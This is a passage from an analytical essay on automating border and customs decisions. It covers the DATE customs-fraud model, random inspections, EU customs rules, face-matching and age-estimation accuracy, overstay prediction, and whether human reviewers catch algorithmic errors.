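Customs can also correct many wrong releases later by examining the importer's accounts and claiming the unpaid duty. This works well if the importing firm still exists, but it doesn't help with cocaine, which may be gone within hours of leaving the port.

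### From the declaration to the open container

When a declaration arrives, software applies rules that officers have written, such as one that selects all meat from a region with a disease outbreak. In newer systems, a model trained on earlier inspections also gives the consignment a score. The system then assigns the consignment to release, a document check or a physical inspection, which may begin with a scan.

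A cargo scanner sends X-rays through the container and records how much radiation gets through, which depends on the density and thickness of the contents. A scan takes minutes and unpacking can take hours, so customs can scan far more containers than it can open. But officers can't prove from an image that a dark block is cocaine, so they still have to open the container before they seize anything.

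The software that marks suspicious shapes in these images raises some false alarms, which officers discover when they open the container. It also misses things, but those containers usually leave unopened, so nobody finds out. Staff who retrain the software on these results will therefore have plenty of examples of false alarms and very few of misses. Risk scores have the same problem.

### The DATE model

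DATE is a model for finding customs fraud that Kim, Tsai and colleagues developed with the WCO and Nigeria's customs service. It looks for importers who pay too little duty by understating the value of their goods, misreporting the origin or using the wrong tariff code. For example, an importer might declare a television (8% duty) as a computer monitor (no duty). DATE doesn't cover goods that smugglers never declare.

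The researchers used 1,932,151 Nigerian import records from 2013 to 2017. Nigeria was then inspecting nearly all imports, which delayed traders but gave the researchers inspection results for honest consignments as well as suspicious ones. Officers had found fraud in 3.83% of the recorded imports.

The model works in three stages.

1. It builds 100 small decision trees, each of which asks up to four yes-or-no questions about a declaration. A tree might ask whether the goods weigh more than 100 kg and then whether there are more than five items. Each path through a tree amounts to a rule, so every declaration ends up with 100 rules that fit it.
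2. It represents each rule as a list of 16 numbers and learns how much weight the rule deserves, given the other rules, the importer and the tariff code. Machine learning researchers call this kind of weighting *attention*.
3. It makes two predictions, the probability of fraud and the extra revenue that an inspection would bring in.

Training adjusts the model to minimise

*L* = *L*<sub>cls</sub> + *αL*<sub>rev</sub> + *λ*‖*Θ*‖².

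*L*<sub>cls</sub> is the penalty for wrong fraud probabilities, and *L*<sub>rev</sub> is the average squared error in the revenue predictions. The last term penalises large parameter values, which helps stop the model from memorising its training data. The researchers set *α*, the weight on revenue, to 10.

Customs can then rank declarations by either prediction and inspect as many of the top-ranked ones as its staff can handle. Kim and colleagues trained the model on declarations from earlier years and tested it on 276,440 from 2017, of which 2.24% were fraudulent.

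| How customs chooses | Share inspected | Inspections that find fraud | Share of all fraud found | Share of recoverable revenue found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most valuable goods first | 1% | 2.8% | 1.2% | 15.2% |
| Importers with the worst records first | 1% | 11.4% | 5.1% | 4.4% |
| Decision trees alone | 1% | 90.0% | 40.2% | 24.6% |
| DATE, by fraud probability | 1% | 92.7% | 41.3% | 45.0% |
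| DATE, by expected revenue | 1% | 82.3% | 36.6% | 49.3% |
| DATE, by fraud probability | 10% | 20.2% | 90.3% | 89.0% |

These are very good results. Even a perfect tool could find only about 45% of the fraud by inspecting 1% of declarations, because there was more than twice as much fraud as there were inspections. Ordinary decision trees also came close to that limit, so DATE's real advantage is that it finds the frauds that cost the most money. (The paper's abstract puts 92.7% precision next to 49.3% of revenue, but the two figures come from different versions of the model.)

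At a 10% inspection rate, DATE would find nine-tenths of the fraud, but officers would also inspect about 22,000 honest consignments. Nigeria was inspecting almost all honest consignments, so this would still be a large reduction.

There are two reasons to doubt that DATE would do this well in a port. The first is that, for fraudulent imports, the researchers had only the values as corrected after inspection, not the values the importers first declared. The model therefore used some information that customs wouldn't have had when choosing what to inspect. The researchers disclosed this and rescaled the values to see how much it mattered, but only a test on live declarations can settle it.

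The other reason is that a record of fraud is partly an officer's opinion. An officer who opens a box can see whether it holds a television or a monitor, but has to judge what a used car is worth. If Nigerian officers were habitually suspicious of some importers' prices, DATE would have learned to predict that suspicion. Customs feedback is therefore imperfect, though better than a visa office's.

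The researchers planned to introduce DATE in stages at two ports that handle nearly 41% of Nigeria's trade. They would first compare its predictions with the results after inspections, then show officers the predictions before inspections, and only then let customs reduce inspections. Green recommends a similar order of testing for government algorithms. The WCO also offers the model to its other members.

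### Why customs needs random inspections

Suppose customs receives 100,000 declarations a week and can inspect 2,000. It chooses 1,800 by score and 200 at random from the remaining 98,200. Inspectors find fraud in 900 of the 1,800 declarations chosen by score. That 50% hit rate is high, but it doesn't measure how much fraud the score misses.

The random inspections fill that gap. If they find 4 frauds, a rate of 2%, the 98,200 declarations probably contain about 1,960. The score would then be catching 900 of roughly 2,860 frauds, less than a third.

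One week's sample is too small to rely on, since 4 frauds in 200 inspections is compatible with about 500 to 5,000 missed frauds a week. After a year, customs will have made 10,400 random inspections, and if the rate holds, the range will narrow to about 1,700 to 2,200 a week.

If officers had opened the next 200 consignments on the list ranked by score, instead of inspecting at random, they might have found 60 frauds rather than 4. A revenue office with monthly targets will be tempted to replace the random inspections in this way.

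Inspecting only the consignments that a model scores as risky would be a mistake, because the model would have little chance to learn about new kinds of fraud. If some importers switch from undervaluing shoes to undervaluing phone parts, a model with no records of the new trick will rank their declarations low, and nobody will open the boxes. Without inspections there will be no records of the fraud, so next month's model will rank the phone parts just as low. If staff treat unopened consignments as honest when they retrain the model, it will learn to score phone parts as safe. But if the trick appears in 300 of the 98,200 declarations, a weekly random sample of 200 has about a 46% chance of including at least one of them in the first week, and about a 91% chance within four weeks.

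Kim, Mai and colleagues tested this in *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (2020), using several years of records from three African countries, labelled M, N and T. While piloting DATE, they had found that changes in trade could badly damage its performance. In country T, for instance, the main source of one category of goods shifted sharply within a few years.

Their simulation began with full inspection and one month of data, then cut the inspection rate by ten percentage points a week until it reached 10% of goods. Each week the model chose which goods to inspect, the simulation revealed results only for those goods, and the researchers retrained the model on them. One version inspected only DATE's top choices, while another chose nine in ten inspections that way and one in ten at random.

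In country T, the version without random checks broke down from time to time, even as its training data grew, while the mixed version stayed stable. The difference was small in the other two countries. The mixed version collected 61.5% of the achievable revenue in country M, against 59.6% for the version without random checks, and 84.0% in country N, against 83.2%. Random checks therefore prevented a collapse where patterns changed, without reducing overall revenue where the old patterns held.

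Selecting goods by score alone can concentrate inspections on a small group of importers. In one comparison, the score-only system used all 410,949 of its inspections on 1,392 importers. In the system with exploratory checks, the score selected goods from 7,944 importers, because those checks had added data on thousands of new ones. Kim and colleagues describe an importer who had made 59 shipments, eight of them fraudulent, without being inspected. An exploratory check then caught a fraud, and the retrained model caught others by the same importer. The score-only system never caught any of them.

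The researchers also tried choosing exploratory checks by picking varied goods for which the model's predictions were uncertain. In country T this brought in 1.6% more revenue than random choice. They still advise customs services to start with a simple method, which seems right, because random checks are easy to explain to importers, who can't work out how to avoid them. The best share of checks to use for exploration isn't always one in ten; for country T it was about three in ten. Dropping the model's score would be foolish, since exploration alone collected only about 52% of the achievable revenue in country N.

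These simulations used old records, so importers could not respond to the system. In practice, importers would notice which goods customs had stopped opening, which may make random checks more useful than they were in the simulations.

Immigration authorities can't use this method as easily, because a random interview might make a harmless traveller miss her connecting flight, and the authority would usually learn little from it.

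### American, European and Nigerian practice

The US Automated Targeting System compares cargo data with enforcement records and risk rules, and officers review the shipments it marks as high-risk. US Customs and Border Protection's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Powered Supply Chain Management* (2025), a presentation to other Pacific countries' customs officials, argues that growing trade is overwhelming traditional methods. It claims that AI identifies high-risk shipments more accurately than those methods, but gives no figures. The agency also plans to automate clearance for trusted traders. The presentation credits AI with a "tamper-proof record of transactions", although this would come from secure record-keeping rather than AI.

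In the EU, carriers' advance declarations go through a system called ICS2. The EU has begun a much larger change with its new customs code, which entered into force in September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches customs overhaul with new data hub and single entry point* (2026). Most of the code's provisions will apply after 12 months, according to Mondaq's *The EU’s Largest Customs Overhaul in Decades is Almost Final* (2026). A shared Data Hub will open for online sales in July 2028 and become compulsory for all importers in March 2034. A new EU Customs Authority in Lille will coordinate risk analysis, but enforcement will stay with national services.

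The code, as set out in the Council of the EU's *Position of the Council at first reading* (2026), divides the choice of what to inspect into four steps.

- A *risk signal* is an indication of a possible risk that comes from automated processing.
- A *risk analysis result* settles whether the risk is present, through either an automatic process or a further human assessment.
- A *control recommendation* proposes what to do about it.
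- A *control decision* is the act by which the customs authority decides whether to carry out a check.

A machine can therefore do the first two steps alone. The definition of the last step mentions the authority but not an individual officer.

A national service that doesn't follow a recommendation will have to explain why to the EU authority, a rule known as "comply or explain". This should stop a port from quietly ignoring a warning in order to keep traffic moving. But an officer who disagrees with a recommendation to open a container will have extra paperwork if she says so and none if she opens it, which discourages independent judgement.

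Release needs even less involvement from officers. Goods will count as released if customs hasn't selected them within a reasonable period, so customs can approve a consignment without taking any action. The most trusted firms, known as *Trust and Check* traders, will be able to release their own goods on behalf of customs. In return, they must give customs access to their electronic records, and customs may still inspect their goods at any time. This arrangement is hard to place on the scale from information to automated decision because the importer makes the decision.

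Nigeria is moving away from the near-total inspection that made DATE possible. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, Nigeria aims to halve physical cargo checks by using AI in a new clearance platform, B'Odogwu, to pick out high-risk containers. Compliant traders should get their goods much faster. But once officers stop opening most containers, Nigeria will no longer have complete records to learn from, so it will need to add random checks.

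Countries with little data of their own might also learn from others. In *Knowledge Sharing via Domain Adaptation in Customs Fraud Detection*, Park, Kim and Cha propose a shared "memory bank" of fraud patterns that several customs services could use without exchanging their trade records.

### When a cargo decision reaches people

Decisions about cargo affect its owners and the drivers who carry it, even though the goods themselves have no rights. If software flags a trailer, the driver waits with it and may miss her next job. If officers then find drugs in the trailer, they will probably question her first, although the software scored only the load.

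A wrong flag hurts small traders more than large ones. Under the new EU code, the importer, exporter or holder of the transit procedure pays for moving and handling goods that customs wants to examine. If this costs €600, it takes 0.3% of the value of a €200,000 load but 20% of the value of a €3,000 load. The importer pays even if officers find nothing wrong.

Schemes for trusted traders add to the imbalance. If 60,000 of the 100,000 declarations come from trusted firms, and customs inspects 0.5% of those, they take up 300 of the 2,000 weekly inspections. The other 1,700 fall on 40,000 declarations, a rate of 4.25%, more than twice the average. This is partly justified, because in DATE's test data, importers who were new to the records committed fraud in 2.51% of their declarations, against 1.60% for those with more than 250 earlier imports. But more than 97% of the newcomers' declarations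 were honest. The EU is keeping an older trusted-trader status so that smaller firms can qualify for some form of trusted status, as Eunews (2026) reports.

Customs should check fresh food faster rather than less often, by scanning it first and keeping a cold room where officers can unpack it. A two-day delay may ruin a container of berries, which is a reason to inspect less, but smugglers hide drugs in fruit because they expect customs to hurry.

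Forced-labour cases are the hardest for this view to accommodate. American law presumes that goods made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, in western China, involve forced labour, and bars them unless the importer proves otherwise. Software can search shipping records for likely links, but neither an X-ray nor a physical inspection can reveal forced labour. Officers have to judge documents about cotton farms and spinning mills, some of which the importer may never have dealt with. A wrongful detention can bankrupt the importer, and releasing goods by mistake supports a business that abuses its workers. Officers also lack the quick, easy feedback that makes other cargo suitable for machines, so these cases are more like visa applications than ordinary cargo checks.

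### What stays with officers

The case for automation covers release and the choice of what to inspect, but it is much weaker for the decisions that follow an inspection. Officers should decide whether goods break the law, whether to seize them and whether to impose a penalty, because these decisions take property or money from someone and often depend on what that person knew. For companies that repeatedly break the rules, Eunews reports fines of 1% to 6% of the value of their imports over the previous 12 months. A seller that imported €50 million of goods in that period could owe up to €3 million.

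The WTO agreement doesn't prevent any of this. The TFA Database's *Article 7* shows that a state keeps its right to examine, detain, seize or confiscate goods even if it releases them before customs has settled the duty.

At this stage, Article 22 of the EU's 2013 customs code requires customs to tell a trader who applies for a decision why it intends to decide against her, and to let her respond before it does so. Customs must then give reasons for an adverse decision and tell her about her right of appeal. Article 8 of the new code keeps these rights, and Article 13 extends them to decisions that nobody applied for. Customs doesn't have to announce an inspection in advance, since a smuggler would then move the goods.

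The exceptions are broad, though. Customs can skip the hearing if it would prejudice a fraud investigation, or if a threat to safety or to the EU's financial interests requires skipping it. Orders not to load a container are also exempt, which is reasonable when the ship leaves that night and customs must act quickly. But an exporter can lose a customer over such an order, and the order may rest on a risk signal that no inspection has confirmed. An officer should look at the data before customs sends the order, and the exporter should be able to get a quick answer afterwards.

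The new code also allows customs to refuse goods that nobody has examined. If officers find that one consignment breaks the rules, they may treat similar goods in other consignments as non-compliant unless the importer proves they comply. For online sellers, a finding of repeated, systematic infringement will count as evidence against all the goods they send for at least six months. Applying a finding to similar goods makes sense for 10,000 identical toys with the same faulty battery, but software that decides which goods count as "similar" could spread one officer's finding to thousands of parcels. An officer should first approve the comparison and open a few of the other parcels.

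The Council of the EU's text at least prevents an authority from shifting responsibility to a computer. A measure still counts as the authority's own when customs takes part in it only by electronic communication through the Data Hub.

The EU's AI Act adds little protection for traders, because its lists of high-risk uses in border control and law enforcement both concern people. Recital 59 says that AI systems specifically intended for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count as high-risk law-enforcement systems. A tool like DATE, which looks for unpaid duty, therefore seems to fall outside the requirements for high-risk systems. That is reasonable when the importer is a supermarket chain, but less so when the importer is a sole trader, because a score based on a sole trader's past declarations is in effect a score of a person. If police used a similar tool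 to assess whether that trader was likely to commit a crime, it could fall under the law-enforcement list, even if the data and the calculation were the same.

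## Whether machines judge travellers more accurately and evenly than officers

Supporters of wider automation want machines to decide wherever machines judge better than officers, and Green wants agencies to prove that a tool works before they use it. Both positions require comparing machines with officers, and the result depends heavily on the task. Software that matches faces well may still be poor at estimating ages, and success at either task is not evidence that a tool can predict who will overstay.

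### Matching a face to a passport

An eGate's software turns the passport photograph and the live picture into two lists of numbers and calculates a face-match score from how similar they are. The *false match rate* is the share of comparisons between different people that reach the gate's threshold, an error that lets an impostor through. The *false non-match rate* is the share of comparisons of the same person that fall below it, an error that sends an honest traveller to an officer. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. In *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), who tests such software at NIST, the US standards institute, describes the threshold as something the system's owner sets to carry out a policy.

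The best algorithms have been good at matching faces for years. According to Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report*, the leaders in 2020 missed 0.25% to 0.35% of true matches. Their thresholds allowed one false match in a million comparisons for visa photographs and one in 100,000 for police mugshots. Grother reports large gains since then. The remaining errors mostly involve very poor pictures, long gaps between photographs, children and injured faces. An authority still using software it bought in 2017 has missed most of the improvement.

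Averages like these hide large differences between groups. Grother shows results for one algorithm, at a threshold that should produce about one false match in 33,000 comparisons. For men aged 20 to 35, the actual rate was about 1 in 24,000 when the software compared men born in Poland with one another, but 1 in 1,550 for men born in Ghana. When it compared a man from Poland with a man from Ghana, there were almost no false matches. But as *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification* (2018) explains, modern passports are hard to alter, so one alternative for impostors is to travel on the genuine passport of someone who looks similar. The relevant rate is therefore the one within a group, which for this algorithm was about 15 times as high for Ghana as for Poland.

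At an eGate, a high false match rate is mainly a security problem, since it makes a stolen Ghanaian passport easier to use but does not delay honest Ghanaians. In a watchlist search, by contrast, a false match flags an innocent traveller. False match rates can also differ more between groups in searches than at eGates. In one of Grother's examples, about 1 in 16 searches for an East Asian woman wrongly returned another East Asian woman, while the rate for Eastern European men was about 1 in 1,300.

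NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes the two errors to different causes. False non-matches depend strongly on the picture. Poor lighting can under-expose dark skin, and a camera that staff haven't adjusted will photograph very tall or short people at a bad angle. An airport can fix much of this with better lamps and cameras. False matches occur even between flawless portraits, because the algorithm gives higher similarity scores to different people from some groups, possibly because it was trained on too few of their faces. An authority could set a stricter threshold for the affected nationalities, but more honest travellers of those nationalities would then fail at the gate.

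Accuracy also varies with age. Grother reports that a 2024 algorithm searched 1.6 million photographs for people pictured ten years earlier and missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose first picture was taken in their early teens. It did best with people aged 30 to 60.

The headline rates hide two further weaknesses. Identical twins, who make up about 0.7% of Americans, usually score as the same person. If a country lets applicants supply their own passport photographs, two people can also blend their faces into one picture, a *morph*, that resembles them both. The resulting passport is genuine, and either person may be able to use it at a gate. Software detects morphs more reliably when it can compare the passport photograph with a live picture, so a border crossing is a better place to look for them than a passport office.

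### How well officers match faces

*Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) reports the best-known test of officers, held at the Sydney passport office on a normal working day. Thirty officers sat at their desks while 34 students came up one at a time with numbered cards. The officer typed in the number and saw a photograph for up to ten seconds. It showed either the student, pictured a few days before, or the student of the same sex who looked most like them. The students didn't know which photograph would appear, so their behaviour couldn't reveal it.

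The officers accepted 14% of the wrong photographs and rejected 6% of the right ones. Experience made no difference, although staff in the study averaged more than eight years in the job. In a second test, with pairs of photographs taken years apart, officers and untrained students, taken together, recognised only 71% of the pairs that showed the same person. The officers took longer than the students and were only slightly more accurate. Some officers got everything right, while others scored below 70% on tests where guessing would give 50%. White and colleagues suspect that officers don't learn from experience because they rarely find out when they have made a mistake.

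These officers issued passports and did not guard a border, so the figures may not carry over exactly. The test was easier than real work in that the photographs were recent and the "impostors" came from a small, varied group of students. It was also artificial because about half of the cards were false, and an officer who expects fraud half the time will reject more people than one who meets an impostor a few times a year.

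Later research has confirmed the main result and found an important exception. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and two colleagues asked people to find an applicant in a list of similar faces that software had picked out. Passport officers who checked about 60 such lists a day made errors on roughly half of them, as did untrained students. The exception is "super-recognisers", people with an unusual natural talent for faces. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023), they scored 97% on a hard matching test, compared with 90% for forensic examiners and 82% for students. Another 2023 study, *Selecting police super-recognisers*, found that super-recognisers far outperformed the examiners when given only two seconds to look, which makes them attractive for a busy passport desk.

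Grother also cites a 2018 comparison of algorithms with forensic examiners, super-recognisers and students, and his own summary is that algorithms are now much more accurate than people. He says they are far superior with strangers' faces, especially when the person comparing the faces is tired, untrained, short of time or looking at a group she seldom sees. These conditions are fairly typical of a passport desk. People may still do better with twins and siblings, with faces they know, and in ruling out a match because of a small feature visible in only one picture.

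This example uses illustrative assumptions to show what the error rates could mean at an airport. Suppose that 100,000 travellers arrive, 20 of them impostors, and that a gate wrongly rejects 1% of honest travellers. The 1% rate is about three times the 2020 leaders' rate on visa photographs, to allow for airport lighting and people in a hurry. The first row uses the false match rate for young Ghanaian men. The second assumes that impostors have found lookalikes close enough for the gate to accept one impostor in 20.

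| Who compares the faces | Honest travellers rejected | Impostors accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| eGate, ordinary impostors | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| eGate, impostors with close lookalikes | 1,000 | 1 |
| Officers with the Sydney error rates | 5,999 | 2.8 |

The gate does better than the officers in both columns, even on the unfavourable assumption about lookalikes. The officers' row is less realistic than it seems, since no airport rejects 6% of its passengers. Real officers probably accept nearly everybody, so they would wrongly reject fewer honest travellers but let in more than three of the 20 impostors. The gate's advantage also shrinks when it refers people to an officer, who sees about 50 honest travellers for every impostor and may let the impostor through.

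For ordinary travellers with decent photographs, machines are more accurate than officers at matching faces to passports. It is harder to say whether they are also more even, because NIST publishes an algorithm's error rates by origin, age and sex, while the Sydney study gives a single rate for officers looking at a mixed group of students. Officers may well be just as uneven as the software.

### Estimating age at Dover

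Software has no passport photo to compare a face with when a young person arrives by small boat without documents and says he is 16. For these cases, the UK Home Office wants to use *facial age estimation*, software trained on many faces of known age to estimate a person's age from a photograph. Live trials should begin in 2027 at Western Jet Foil, a reception centre in Dover, according to Financial Express' *UK to deploy AI tool to detect adult migrants posing as children*.

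*Facial age estimation* (Home Office, 2026) describes the software as a source of extra information for officers, who will still decide. At present, officers may treat someone who claims to be a child as an adult only if two of them independently think his appearance and manner "very strongly suggest" that he is significantly over 18. If they doubt his claim but that standard isn't met, they treat him as a child and the local authority looks into his age. Officers won't use the software on anyone they already accept as a child.

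The Home Office itself says that even the top age-estimation systems are wrong by about 2.5 years on average for people aged 16 to 18. Newer software may be better. Biometric Update's *NIST age estimation results show why rankings change by use case* covers tests that NIST updated on 6 November 2026, in which the best algorithm for ages 13 to 17 had an average error of 1.45 years. However, NIST measured that error on Mexican visa photographs, and the result may not hold for people photographed after a night in a dinghy.

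By a rough calculation, a tool with an average error of 2.5 years would put 26% of people who are exactly 16 at 18 or over. With an average error of 1.45 years, the share would be 14%. The calculation assumes that the tool's errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, so their standard deviation is about 1.25 times the average error, or about 3.1 years for an average error of 2.5 years.

The results for the Home Office's supplier are worse than that. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit investigative newsroom, analysed NIST's data on software that the German company Cognitec had submitted in April 2026. The software classed more than a third of 16-year-olds as adults in good photographs from an immigration office, and more than two-thirds in webcam pictures from a border. The typical estimate from the border pictures must therefore be over 18. This means the software overestimates the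 ages of most of these teenagers at a border, a systematic error rather than random scatter, and developers might be able to correct it.

Lighthouse Reports also obtained an internal Home Office report from April 2025. Officials had tested seven algorithms on 2.5 million images, mostly visa and residence permit photographs. Even the best supplier's software, possibly Cognitec's, judged the average 17-year-old to be over 18. Its average error for men and boys from sub-Saharan Africa was double that for other groups. For girls from the region it was 4.6 years, enough for the software to judge some 14-year-olds to be adults. Officers would use the tool most on sub-Saharan Africans, who were the largest group in disputed age cases in 2025, and its estimates for them were the least accurate.

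For about 500 people, the officials also had pictures from the first encounter, which were routinely worse than later ones. They couldn't tell whether the software did poorly on these pictures because of the camera or because a hard journey had made people look older. The Home Office can buy a better camera for Dover, but that wouldn't help if the journey was the cause.

In reply, the department told Lighthouse Reports that the tool would not overrule human judgement and that officers would treat people as children when in doubt. The department has also commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to review the testing independently. Cognitec said that every algorithm in NIST's tests is biased and that its own has low bias compared with software of similar accuracy. The November results partly support the company, since one of its algorithms had the third-lowest average bias in Biometric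 Update's comparison of 12 groups.

### Raising the age threshold

One way to protect children is to class someone as an adult only if the software estimates their age at well above 18. Shops that sell alcohol do this when they ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification. In the November tests, with the threshold at 25, the most cautious algorithm classed only 0.2% of under-age males and 0.3% of under-age females as adults in airport pictures. The choice of supplier still matters a lot, because another new entry classed 13.8% of under-age females as adults.

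A high threshold makes the software class many adults as children and widens the relative gap between groups. Lighthouse Reports calculated that with a threshold of 18, a 16-year-old from West Africa was more than twice as likely as one from Eastern Europe to be misclassified as an adult by Cognitec's software. With a threshold of 24, the West African was more than ten times as likely. A higher threshold can still reduce errors for both groups, so the wider ratio isn't a reason to keep the threshold low. Suppose the error rate falls from 50% to 10% for West African teenagers and from 24% to 1% for Eastern Europeans. The ratio rises from about two to ten, but the software misclassifies 40 fewer of every 100 West African teenagers. The remaining mistakes fall almost entirely on one group, and an authority that adopted the higher threshold would have to justify that.

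Software with a high threshold could be useful when its estimate is well above 18. An estimate of 32 is real evidence that someone is an adult, provided that the software performs as well on Dover's pictures as it did on NIST's. An estimate of 19 is almost worthless, and the hardest disputes are about people close to 18.

### What a mistake about age does

A child whom officers class as an adult goes into adult accommodation and may face detention. According to Biometric Update's *UK migrant age assessment errors intensify debate over biometric age estimation*, the Helen Bamber Foundation, a human rights charity, has found children as young as 14 sharing rooms with adult strangers. The mistake also harms the child's asylum claim. *Classified Before Heard* (Jha, 2026) lists the protections the child loses, including a responsible adult at the interview, a more generous benefit of the doubt,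 and attention to forms of persecution specific to children.

The opposite mistake puts an adult among children, in a foster home or a classroom, where he may be a danger to them. He also takes up a place and money that a council could have used for a child. The Home Office is right to treat this as a child protection issue as well as an immigration one. Placing a child among adults is the worse mistake, though, because a council can watch a doubtful young man in its care and reassess him, while a child in an adult hostel may have nobody to protect him.

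### How often officers get ages wrong

The government's case for the tool rests partly on the number of adults who claim to be children. LBC's *AI face-scanning tool to check age of asylum seekers* reports that officers made initial age assessments of 6,420 people in the year to March 2026 and classed 43% as adults. POST, the UK Parliament's research office for science and technology, makes clear that this figure counts officers' first decisions, which are themselves in dispute. Financial Express, citing the BBC, describes the people classed as adults as "later found to be adults", which makes the figure sound like the result of an investigation.

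Many of those decisions turn out to be wrong. Between July and December 2025, officers classed 1,885 people as adults, and later assessments found that 326 of them, or 17%, were children. Another 377 were still waiting for a decision, according to Biometric Update, so the share may rise. Jha also cites the chief inspector of borders, who examined a sample of 100 initial decisions. In that sample, local authorities had later decided the cases of 29 people whom officers had treated as adults, and found that 22 were children. That proportion probably overstates the general error rate, because people who look clearly adult are less likely to reach a second assessment.

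The officers' 17% and the software's two-thirds measure different things, so they don't show that officers are four times as good. The 17% is the share of people classed as adults who were really children, and the two-thirds is the share of 16-year-olds whom the software classed as adults. Suppose officers assess 100 children and 900 adults, and class all the adults correctly but also class 67 of the children as adults. Only 7% of the 967 people they class as adults will be children, although they have misclassified two-thirds of the children. To compare officers with the software, the Home Office would need to know what share of children of each age the officers class as adults.

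The second assessment can also be wrong. Social workers talk to the young person at length and consider his history, and the British Association of Social Workers argues that this makes them the best judges of age. They are probably better than a camera or an officer at a quayside, but they still have no birth certificate to check their conclusions against.

### Predicting overstay, fraud or danger

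Some border tools are designed to predict what a person will do. ETIAS will apply risk indicators to visa-exempt travellers, and Yang and colleagues note that EU legislators also allowed such indicators for the Visa Information System in 2021. It is hard to tell how accurately officers or machines make such predictions, because nobody learns what the refused applicants would have done.

Suppose officers consider 10,000 visa applications, refuse 2,000 and grant 8,000, and 400 (5%) of the visitors they admit overstay. A company offers a tool that would also refuse 2,000 applications, including 1,200 that the officers refused. The other 800 are from people the officers admitted, of whom 100 overstayed. The tool would also admit 800 people whom the officers refused.

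With the tool, 8,000 people would still get visas. The officers also admitted 7,200 of them, and records show that 300 of those overstayed. The authority has no such records for the other 800, whom the officers refused. The tool's overstay rate could therefore be anywhere from 3.75%, if none of the 800 would have overstayed, to 13.75%, if all of them would have. The tool is better than the officers only if fewer than 100 of the 800 would have overstayed, and further analysis of the same files cannot establish whether that is so.

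If a company reports that its tool agrees with officers in 90% of past cases, that figure only measures how well the tool imitates them, including their mistakes.

Fraud records can also reflect how often officers check. If officers check applicants from one city three times as often, they may record three times as much fraud there even when the true rate is the same everywhere. Danger is even harder to predict because so few travellers commit a serious attack that there are hardly any cases to learn from. When a flagged traveller does nothing, nobody knows whether he was harmless or whether the questioning deterred him.

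For overstays, at least, an authority can recover some of the missing information about refused applicants. Suppose it assigns files at random, and a lenient officer grants 900 visas out of 1,000 applications while a stricter one grants 700. If 54 of the lenient officer's visitors overstay and 28 of the stricter officer's do, the 200 extra visas led to about 26 extra overstays, a rate of 13%. This estimate applies to borderline applicants, whom some officers refuse, and not to people whom every officer refuses. It also assumes that the lenient officer would have admitted everyone the stricter officer did. The exit records in the EES should make such comparisons easier.

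Missing outcomes also make it hard to judge whether a tool is fair. If it refuses 30% of applicants from one country and 10% from another, it may be biased, or the risks may really differ. If admitted visitors from the first country hardly ever overstay and those from the second often do, the tool may be applying a stricter standard to the first group. But this comparison can mislead, because a group's average is weak evidence of how the tool treats borderline cases. One country might send many visitors who are obviously safe, which would lower its overstay rate even if the tool treated doubtful applicants from both countries alike.

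### Trials that could answer the question

An authority could test face matching by repeating the Sydney experiment at a working border. Volunteers would carry the passports of people who resemble them and go through both the eGates and the officers' desks on ordinary days, without the staff knowing when. The trial would have to last for months to keep impostors as rare as they really are. The authority should report both error rates by age, sex and origin, for officers as well as machines. It would also help to know how many impostors there are, but *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy* (2017) notes that the scale of the problem at the UK border is unknown.

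A trial of age estimation needs people whose real ages can be proved. The Home Office could photograph everyone at Dover, have officers record their decisions without seeing the software's estimates, and compare both with the documented ages of those who later obtain reliable papers. The result would be imperfect, because young people with documents may differ from those without, but it would be far better evidence than visa photographs from Mexico. If officers and software both misjudge a large share of 16-year-olds, it would be sensible to let neither decide, and to treat anyone plausibly near 18 as a child and send them to a social worker.

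To test predictions of overstaying, a government would have to admit some people it would normally refuse. It could take applicants whom only the officers or only the tool would refuse, admit a random half of them, and count how many leave on time. The applicants would only gain from this. Ministers would dislike the trial because every overstay would look like an official mistake. However, the authority already admits overstayers unknowingly and learns less from them. No government could run the same trial with suspected terrorists, so claims that a tool predicts danger better than officers do will remain largely untested. An authority that uses such a tool should therefore not present its score as a measured probability.

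## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

Officers and software both misjudge faces, ages and risks, so authorities usually combine them and expect officers to notice when the software is wrong. This helps only if officers can tell the software's errors from its correct results, and Green doubts that they can. Psychologists have tested this mostly with faces, because researchers know the right answer in those tests.

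### Checking a face match

Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, asked 160 Americans whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The participants got 82.2% right when they judged 40 pairs alone. For another 40 pairs, they also saw the answers of a simulated face recognition system, which they knew to be right 95% of the time, and they got 91.3% right. They would have scored higher by copying all the system's answers.

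Carragher and Hancock had seen the same pattern in five earlier experiments. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) found it again with 129 people who had two, five or ten seconds to look at each pair of faces.

| Experiment | People alone | People with the system | System alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carragher and colleagues, 160 people | 82.2% | 91.3% | 95% |
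| Carragher and colleagues, earlier data from 101 people | 75.8% | 85.0% | 97.6% |
| Hua and colleagues, 129 people | 65.3% | 78.9% | 92.3% |

A little algebra shows why a fairly good reviewer can make a very good system worse. Let *a* be the share of the system's verdicts that are right, *u* the share of right verdicts that the reviewer overturns, and *v* the share of wrong verdicts that she corrects. Together they are right in

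*a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)*v*

of all cases. This is better than *a* only if *v*/*u* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). With a system that is right 95% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong verdict as a right one. With a system that is right 99.9% of the time, she must be more than 999 times as likely. The 160 Americans must have overturned at least about 4% of the right verdicts, and a reviewer who does that has to correct about three quarters of the wrong ones just to break even.

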